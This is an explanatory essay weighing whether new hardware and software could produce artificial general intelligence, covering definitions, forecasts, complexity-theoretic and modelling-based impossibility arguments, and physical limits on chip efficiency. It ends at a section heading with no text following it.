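# Could new hardware and software produce artificial general intelligence, and how soon?

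## What is being asked, and what would count as new

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks people can; some definitions add physical work. Researchers have argued about whether and when anyone will build it since their field began. Much of the current argument is between people who say there will never be enough computing power for AGI and people who reply that this is true, at most, of today's hardware and software, both of which keep changing.

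Both positions can be defended. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they presented as a proof that reaching AGI through machine learning is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but requires resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to supply them. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes that proof. The other position draws support from the growth of computing power. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Nobody can settle the disagreement as it stands, because "AGI", "new" and "far off" each have several meanings, and the answer depends on which are used.

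### What the machine would have to do

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects it in two to three years. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Those models wrote badly, but a user could ask them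 anything, which is what he means by "general". In one year, then, well-informed people placed AGI in the past, the present and the near future, though they probably don't disagree that much about what the machines can do.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and propose a way to measure it. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, but their zero scores on storing new long-term memories still matter, because under equal weights a system could reach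 90% and still be unable to learn anything lasting on the job.

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best defense of this approach, arguing that AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition may as well measure that effect. The paper also objects that economic value is not a cognitive property, and that the definition mixes what a system can do with what it costs to deploy.

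The two approaches differ most over physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so a machine with no body could score 100%. But much paid work consists of lifting, repairing, driving and nursing, so a system without physical skills may fall short of the economic standard. *Physical AI* (2026) goes further and sets the goal of "Physical AGI", a system that handles unfamiliar problems in the real world reliably, in many domains, and about as well as capable people do. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework takes a middle position. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. Liang (2026), in *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin takes the opposite view.

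Adding physical work also changes the question about computing power. Robots need motors, sensors and practice, and faster chips help with only part of this because they can't speed up practice in the real world.

The wording of a forecasting question can change the dates people give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labor, the median year was 2116. Sarma and colleagues think the second target requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the 69-year gap, but they also warn that different framings of a single target can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

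### How present systems work

When people say that "current methods" will or will not reach AGI, they mean a fairly specific set of techniques centered on the transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, determine what it does. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the network passages from an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. Over trillions of words, this lowers the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts text it has not seen.

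A network at this stage continues text. To make it useful, developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. Each attempt is scored, often by an automatic check of whether the program runs correctly, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. These later stages once used relatively little computation, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year they have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the amount they use.

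Then the developers freeze the weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from its conversations with users. It can use information in the current text, but only while that text is available. Developers can still improve performance by using more computation for each answer. They let the model write out long chains of intermediate reasoning, produce several attempts and choose among them, look up documents, or run other programs.

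All of this happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar digital chips, which do many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and they rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second. That rating can be misleading because the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory before it can multiply them. If fetching takes longer than multiplying, the arithmetic circuits sit idle, and doubling their speed gains nothing. Engineers call this the memory bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processor, or from chip to chip, can take up most of the running time.

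Better software can substitute for more hardware. If a new training method reaches the old performance with a third of the FLOP, the same machines can do the work of three times as many. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Genewein and colleagues estimate its annual growth from three factors. Better chips are the smallest, delivering about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, while spending on chips grows about 2.5 times and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 because every factor is uncertain. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

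The measure works only if the old method could have reached the same performance with enough extra computation. If a new method does something the old one could not do with any amount of computation, no multiplier can describe the gain.

### Evolution and paradigm shift

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind see a fairly broad consensus that the recipe just described is insufficient for human-level AGI. They divide possible additions or changes into two groups. The first, evolutions of the paradigm, keeps the basic design and includes much longer or practically unlimited context, working memory, continual learning (lasting learning after training that doesn't erase what the model learned before), and training agents to make sound decisions in interactive environments. Large research communities already work on all of these with full-sized models, and Genewein and colleagues expect that AGI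 will need some of them.

Paradigm shifts change the design itself, such as by introducing a completely new kind of network or a new way of optimizing it. Examples include networks of spiking neurons on neuromorphic hardware (chips that imitate features of nerve cells), analog computing, pretraining by reinforcement learning from the start, and explicit world models (internal models of how an environment changes, which a system can use to plan). Genewein and colleagues suspect that such shifts will come mainly once researchers reach the limits of the evolutions, and think the shifts are nearly impossible to predict.

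The line between paradigm shifts and evolutions is blurry. World models count as a shift when a designer builds them in explicitly, but as an evolution when they emerge in a large network or are added to one. Mamba is discussed among the evolutions even though it does away with the transformer's central mechanism. The classification seems to depend partly on whether many people already work on an approach at full scale, in which case it counts as an evolution. That is a sensible guide to what one can forecast, but it means that an approach classed as a paradigm shift today may be classed as an evolution next year. It also makes the claim that "current methods cannot do it" hard to pin down, because the set of current methods keeps growing. Heavy reinforcement learning and long reasoning at the time of use, for example, are additions to plain pretraining.

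### New algorithms, new chips, or both

The distinction between evolution and shift cuts across another one, which concerns where the novelty lies.

Sometimes only the algorithm is new, as with Mamba, which runs on chips already in data centers. A transformer compares each word in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. With Mamba, the work only doubles. Such an improvement needs no new factory, and a competitor can copy it once the idea is public.

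A new chip for existing algorithms runs them faster or for less money. An ordinary transformer running on a digital chip that places memory right beside the arithmetic circuits, for example, would still give essentially the same answers. Developers might put the savings into larger training runs, which could well yield abilities that smaller runs did not. But with the chip alone, the model's weights would still be frozen after training. If the missing ingredient is a way to keep learning, the chip would only make it less expensive to search for one.

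Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips need new hardware and new software at the same time. Their artificial neurons stay silent most of the time and send brief pulses, which saves energy on a chip that can take advantage of the inactivity, but much less on a GPU, which is built for dense arithmetic. Researchers rarely test an algorithm at large scale if it runs badly on GPUs, and few customers buy a chip that has no proven algorithm to run. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about paradigm shifts in general. Researchers may recognize a new paradigm only at sufficient scale, and reaching that scale takes heavy investment and may have to be done with tools that do not suit it.

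### What "far off" can mean

Some people who call AGI far off mean that it will never come. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, "not merely distant or difficult". Answering that claim requires an argument about what machines can do in principle, rather than evidence that chips and software are improving.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a related claim, which concerns how fast the required computation grows rather than how expensive it is. Suppose the computation a problem requires doubles each time the problem grows by one unit. The ten-billion-fold gain that Genewein and colleagues project for a decade would then let us solve problems only about 33 units larger, since 2 multiplied by itself 33 times is roughly 8.6 billion. Another decade of the same gain would add another 33. If AGI required solving a large problem of this type, better hardware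 would hardly help. A critic of the claim would have to find a fault in the proof or show that AGI does not require solving that problem.

Another group thinks AGI requires a discovery nobody has made yet. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that models which predict text word by word lack world models, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer. The prospect of "software changes" is hardly an objection to LeCun's view, since he already thinks they are needed. People in this group still disagree about how hard the discovery will be, and Sarma and colleagues find that their estimates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

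Finally, the obstacle may be cost or physics. In that case, engineers know roughly what to build, but building it would take too much money, energy or manufacturing capacity, or would run into limits on how fast data can move. The reply about new hardware and software is strongest here, because people can measure each of these obstacles and check whether it is changing.

### Whether and when

A convincing case that AGI could happen would still leave its date open. LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible, but his range of likely arrival dates has a long tail. Forecasters can extrapolate from past growth in computation, but they have no similar record for an unknown discovery. An argument that depends on such a discovery can therefore support the claim that AGI will arrive someday, but it provides very little evidence about which decade.

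Predicted dates for AGI can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when ordinary products use it and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring did, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The dispute over chips and methods is mostly about when the capability will first exist.

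Any estimate has to start from what machines could already do by December 2026. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft fixes. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, placed in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning remained weak points.

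## Theoretical arguments that no machine could do it

An impossibility argument applies to future machines only if it covers more than the machines that existed when it was made. In a 1969 book, the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, cannot represent certain functions. The proof was correct, but it does not apply to networks with more layers, and today's models have many. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no model trained on text alone could. Its successor, GPT-3, could do such sums.

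*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit involved. A task may be uncomputable, so that no algorithm could do it even with unlimited time. It may be computable but intractable, requiring more computation than is feasible. Or a suitable program may exist, but learning it would take more data than anyone could feasibly collect. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of skeptical arguments are about learning from data, even when they sound stronger. These arguments usually apply to one kind of learner, so a different kind might succeed. Some skeptics also hold that a machine could never truly understand language, whatever it wrote. The definitions of AGI discussed above concern what a system can do, so this claim could be true without ruling out AGI.

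Three arguments, if sound, would rule out artificial general intelligence on future machines as well as present ones. One comes from complexity theory, one from the limits of mathematical modeling, and one from logic.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues make the conditions as favorable as they can. The engineer has perfect data on human behavior, without noise or bias, and can use any learning method, including "any possible future methods", at no cost. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist.

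Each piece of data is a pair, consisting of a situation s and a behavior that a person might show in it. Strings of 0s and 1s describe both, and n is the length of the string for the situation. For each situation, B(s) is the set of human-like behaviors, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. The engineer's program can be no longer than some limit K, which stands for the available memory. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to use the data to find a program A, within that limit, for which

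Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program chooses a human-like behavior in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. The engineer only has to succeed with some probability δ(n).

Both ε and δ can be tiny, and they may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 64 possible behaviors, 16 of them are human-like in any given situation, and n is 100. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time. If the margin is 1/n³, or one in a million, a program that succeeds 25.0001% of the time is good enough.

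Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, as one can check a completed sudoku. A method is quick if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way of solving it would provide a quick way of solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps, a typical rate of growth for the best known methods, needs about 10³⁰.

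To show that AI-by-Learning is this hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the data are strings with yes-or-no labels. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Although the two cases are very different, telling them apart is hard because a short program that predicts the labels can be extremely hard to find even when it exists.

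If some method M could solve AI-by-Learning quickly, it could also be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. For any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, one would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, run M on the data, and test the resulting program on new data. One would repeat this many times and keep the best score. M will almost certainly produce at least one program that clearly beats a coin toss if a perfect program exists, and it cannot produce a good program if none exists, so one can tell from the best score which case is true. But Perfect-vs-Chance is supposed to have no quick solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

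The argument does not depend on neural networks, GPUs or any other present technology. If the theorem means what van Rooij and colleagues take it to mean, the conclusion also holds for new hardware and software. Faster chips would hardly help, for the reason given earlier. A quantum computer would probably not help much either, because computer scientists generally doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the conclusion to major parts of the mind, such as language and perception. They reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable. In their view, any system that engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

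### Why the proof does not reach human behavior

Michael Guerzhoy, the University of Toronto researcher who drew up the classification above, explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* why it does not mean that. The data come from human behavior in the informal description of the problem, but in the proof they can come from anywhere, as long as a computer could generate them quickly. The proof needs this freedom because M has to work on whatever strings and labels a case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains, and these have nothing to do with people. A method might be excellent at learning human behavior but useless on arbitrary labels, and its existence would not contradict anything Hirahara proved.

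Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Every step still works when "human-like behavior" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph". The proof would therefore imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. To address the objection that the network may have solved an intractable problem, Guerzhoy offers a simpler example. The task is to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that learning this task is intractable too, even though it is plainly easy.

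The mistake is to treat one problem as if it were as hard as the whole class it belongs to. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. This is NP-hard in general, but if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most two variables, that structure lets a computer solve it quickly. Human behavior also has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in sentences that others can follow.

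Guerzhoy reads the theorem as showing only that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s. A likely example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern fully general solutions to problems of unlimited size. That claim is too sweeping, since encryption relies on some computations being hard in practice, but the reason given for it describes fairly well what went wrong in the argument from the theorem.

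The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues gives no minimum for the difficulty of the real task, because they made Dr. Ingenia's task harder in one way, by requiring a method that works on any data whatsoever. They stress that the real task can only be harder than Dr. Ingenia's, which they made easier in several ways, such as by supplying perfect data and setting a very low passing mark.

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behavior mathematically and then show that this behavior in particular is hard to learn. The description alone would be difficult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no formal meaning, because people differ so much in culture, education and the tools they have. It adds that even a fixed human standard would reflect skill at the kinds of tasks people have adapted to, rather than skill at problems in general.

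Another possible repair is to find some part of human behavior that is impossible to learn. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms scramble their inputs beyond recovery. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave them out, the task can become unnatural, like predicting the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Failing at this would not make a machine less intelligent than a person, because other people would fail too.

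A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to favor some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, so it looked for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs. No learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, but the right bias can make a large difference on a particular one. Much research on new algorithms is in effect a search for better biases. Researchers don't know whether they will find one good enough for AGI, but nobody has proved it impossible.

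AI-by-Learning requires behavior that people might show, whereas AGI requires doing tasks about as well as people. A chess program that beats everyone with moves no person would consider fails the first requirement even though it excels at chess. Developers also use more than samples of human behavior. In reinforcement learning, automatic checks score a model's own attempts, which is information Dr. Ingenia doesn't have.

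Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved the opposite, that human behavior is learnable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Their paper is a fair challenge to anyone who says that machine learning is bound to produce AGI.

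### Missing models and unpredictable lives

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the obstacle to artificial general intelligence is mathematical modelling, not speed or hardware. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms, in their view, implement mathematical models. If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce what the system does. They believe that human intelligence comes from a system that cannot be adequately modelled, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such "complex systems", as they use the term, evolve, depend on context, and have no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can describe parts of them for limited purposes, but never the whole.

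The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. These factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. The typical player therefore loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, a few extremely lucky players bring the expected average after 100 rounds to about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

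Machine learning depends on averages too. Training reduces the average error on past examples, and the standard theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. A conversation, for instance, keeps creating new contexts and changing what the speakers intend. They conclude that past data are never an adequate sample of what comes next, so even excellent results in training don't guarantee good results on new examples.

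The gamble gives Landgrebe and Smith's argument less support than it needs. It is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code can simulate it. A program that observed enough rounds would learn both factors and the odds, because the rule stays the same even though a player's wealth never settles down. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that it does not generalize to real complex systems. Their case therefore depends on the claim that nobody can find learnable rules behind the changes in human life, and non-ergodicity alone does not establish that. The lack of a guarantee does not establish it either, because a method without one may still work. People usually manage, for example, without any guarantee that past experience will apply tomorrow.

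Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. They distrust most existing tests of this prediction, with some reason. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently in a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test does not show that machines lack the ability to handle new material.

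Some of the 2026 results described earlier count against the idea that a trained model can handle only what it has already seen. The games in which GPT-6 Astra did well were unfamiliar to it, and a security hole that nobody had found before could not have been in the training data. These results do not settle how machines would cope with open-ended surroundings over months or years, which matters most to Landgrebe and Smith.

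### Two arguments that machines could do it

Landgrebe and Smith also respond to two theoretical arguments for AGI. One relies on universal approximation theorems, by which a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. So if intelligent behavior is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

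Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training could find them. They also object that the theorems concern a fixed function on a fixed region, while the situations people face keep changing. They are right about training, so the theorems alone are no reason to expect AGI. But the theorems do answer the objection that neural networks are too simple to represent intelligent behavior, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that representation is not the limiting factor.

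The other argument comes from physics. The Church–Turing thesis of 1936 holds that a simple idealized computer, the Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He showed that this would take a quantum computer. Since the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate it and so do whatever it does.

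Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and argue that it would not help engineers even if it were true. To simulate a brain this way, engineers would need the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that affect them, which nobody can obtain. They also object that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain and could not predict an open environment.

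The point about measurement is good. The principle supports the view that a computer could be intelligent, but it provides no practical way to make an intelligent computer. The objection about prediction is much weaker, because a living brain also follows only one history and cannot predict everything around it. A simulation that did as well as a brain would be an AGI.

### Does the builder need a full model?

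The missing models matter only if engineers need them. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, examines the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made their case. Rapaport finds that the book relies on the strong premise that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a model that can predict the system's behavior.

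Rapaport rejects this premise. He says AI researchers want a machine that can do what people do, and that it need not work the way a brain does or be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have that either. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Engineers have also built steam engines without being able to model everything that happens inside them.

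He also objects that the book moves from "no known mathematics can model complex systems" to "no possible mathematics can". Only a limit on all possible mathematics would constrain future researchers, and the book doesn't prove that one exists. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. But they mostly describe how hard modeling is and cite famous physicists who thought that the necessary revolution in mathematics would never come.

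The history of intelligence gives another reason to doubt the premise. Evolution produced the human brain through variation and selection, without a model of anything. Children learn to talk and to get along with other people without a theory of how they do it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they say brains can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. By their own account, then, a physical system copes with an unpredictable world even though nobody designed it from a model.

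Landgrebe and Smith answer that evolution is itself a complex system, which engineers cannot reproduce in a machine. That may be true of evolution as a whole, but developers of neural networks already do something similar on a smaller scale. They choose a goal and a training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of weights that nobody chose or fully understands. Landgrebe and Smith would call the trained network an implicit model and say that it can capture only part of a complex system. Experiments would then have to settle how much a machine must capture to do the tasks people do.

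### Gödel's theorem and Penrose's physics

An older argument relies on a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) attributes the argument to the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it in books from 1989 and 1994. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". The statement is true, so the rules can't prove it. A computer that proves theorems follows a set of formal rules, so there is a statement of this kind that it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so is not equivalent to that computer or, by the same reasoning, to any other.

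The standard reply is that the mathematician can prove only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. A computer that follows the rules can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent. But rules that described the mathematician's own mind would be immensely complicated, and nobody has shown that people could know that they are consistent. People also contradict themselves fairly often, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out an error-prone machine that does as well as an error-prone person.

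Penrose's version of the argument would make a new kind of hardware necessary for AGI, but would not make AGI impossible. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose suggests that human thought may be computation, but of a kind that a Turing machine cannot do. Penrose looks for its source in a future theory of how quantum states collapse. If he is right, no ordinary computer can match the human mind, however fast it is. The quantum computers that companies are now developing could not either, since they can compute only what a Turing machine can, though sometimes much faster. A device that used the same physics as the brain might succeed, but nobody has yet found the physics that Penrose's argument requires.

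### The brain as an existence proof

A common reply to all these arguments is that human brains are physical objects that can do the tasks in question, so the laws of physics must allow some physical system to do them. Someone who thinks the mind depends on an immaterial soul would reject this, but van Rooij and colleagues, Landgrebe and Smith, and Penrose could all accept it. They disagree about whether anyone could build such a system, and what it would have to be made of.

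Guerzhoy has a stronger argument, based on how brains came about. The Earth, a physical system, produced beings with human-level language. If producing a system with that ability is computationally intractable, either something exponentially unlikely happened here or computer scientists are wrong to believe that NP-hard problems have no quick solutions. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that belief, but it is easier to drop the assumption of intractability and accept that this task, like the formulas with two variables per condition, is not one of the hard cases. He acknowledges, however, that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence does not show that this was likely. If evolution needed extraordinary luck, engineers might need it too.

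Children provide evidence that is less open to this objection, because billions of them have succeeded. A child learns to behave in ways that count as human from a limited sample of what other people do and say. If the Ingenia theorem ruled out learning human behavior from examples, children couldn't learn it that way either. But children begin with brains shaped by evolution, which gives them an inductive bias that suits the task. Their success doesn't show that engineers will find an equally good bias, or that text, video and simulated practice can replace growing up among people. It also doesn't show whether ordinary digital chips are suitable or how much computing power they would need.

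We also cannot tell from the existence of brains when anyone will build a machine that can do the same things. People could always see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but they could not have predicted from birds that the first airplane would fly in 1903.

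## Physical limits, and whether chips can still improve

The existence of brains shows that physics allows general intelligence, but physics also limits how much calculation a chip can do with a given amount of energy. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that chips are close to their limits. He developed widely used methods for running AI models on shorter, less precise numbers, a major source of recent gains in speed.

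### The case that chips have stopped improving

Dettmers starts from the fact that computation happens in physical space, so a processor has to move data to its arithmetic circuits before combining it there. Smaller transistors make combining data more efficient but help much less with moving it, because in his account the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. His example is caches, the small memories on a chip that hold recently used data. Large caches are slower than small ones built with the same technology because most of their contents sit farther from the arithmetic circuits. He also writes that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area, and that engineers could easily add more arithmetic circuits but the memory couldn't supply them with data.

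Measurements of energy use support his point about moving data. In a January 2026 talk at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy showed figures from 2016. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers took about 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching data took about 10 picojoules from the nearest cache, 100 from the farthest, and 1,300 to 2,600 from separate memory chips. Newer figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) still imply that reading a 16-bit number from separate memory takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

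Arithmetic speed is also growing faster than memory speed. According to Hennessy's Stanford slides, arithmetic became 50 times faster between the second and seventh generations of Google's AI chips, while the flow of data from memory became only 12 times faster. The seventh-generation chip therefore has to do about four times as many calculations as the second with each byte it fetches, or some of its circuits will sit idle. However, Hennessy's figures show that memory took up 44% of the silicon on the second-generation chip, from 2017, and arithmetic 39%, so memory did not fill almost the whole chip.

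Dettmers then argues that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once. These include 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor), 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He expects some further gains from better memory and better connections among the GPUs in a rack, but thinks the rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

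Dettmers's forecast follows from this. Steady progress in AI requires exponentially more computation. While GPUs improved exponentially, roughly linear growth in spending was enough, but now spending has to grow exponentially. Dettmers concluded that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained. He doesn't expect software to compensate, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal and thinks related ideas bring diminishing returns. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, and considers data for training robots too expensive to collect.

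### How short a number can get

The move to shorter numbers is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 different values, while 4 bits can represent only 16. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an article from NVIDIA's research division, describes a format whose only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To make so few values useful, the software divides a model's weights into blocks of 16 and stores a scaling factor for each block. With a factor of 0.01, a block can hold weights between −0.06 and 0.06, and a block of larger weights can use a larger factor. Including the factors, each weight takes about 4.5 bits.

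A chip using 4-bit numbers moves only a little over a quarter as much data as one using 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic circuits shrink even more, because the number of transistors in a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small. Huang and colleagues report that converting the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4 lowered its scores on two tests by one point each and raised its score on a third by two. For a model with 405 billion weights, pretraining in 4 bits was about 1.9 times as fast as in 8 bits. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, is harder to run in 4 bits and remains a research problem.

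SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GB200 NVL72 · Precision Comparison* benchmarks the same model on the same NVIDIA chips in both formats. With 4-bit numbers, each chip produced 2.2 times as much text when it served many users at a modest speed, and 4.9 times as much when each user got fast responses.

After 4 bits come 2 bits, which allow four values, and then 1 bit, which allows two. Some systems already store temporary data in 2 bits, with extra steps to recover the lost accuracy. Dettmers thinks manufacturers have already adopted the best formats and any further change will trade speed against memory. He may be wrong about exactly where the useful limit lies, but the number of bits can't be halved many more times.

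### Fu's reply

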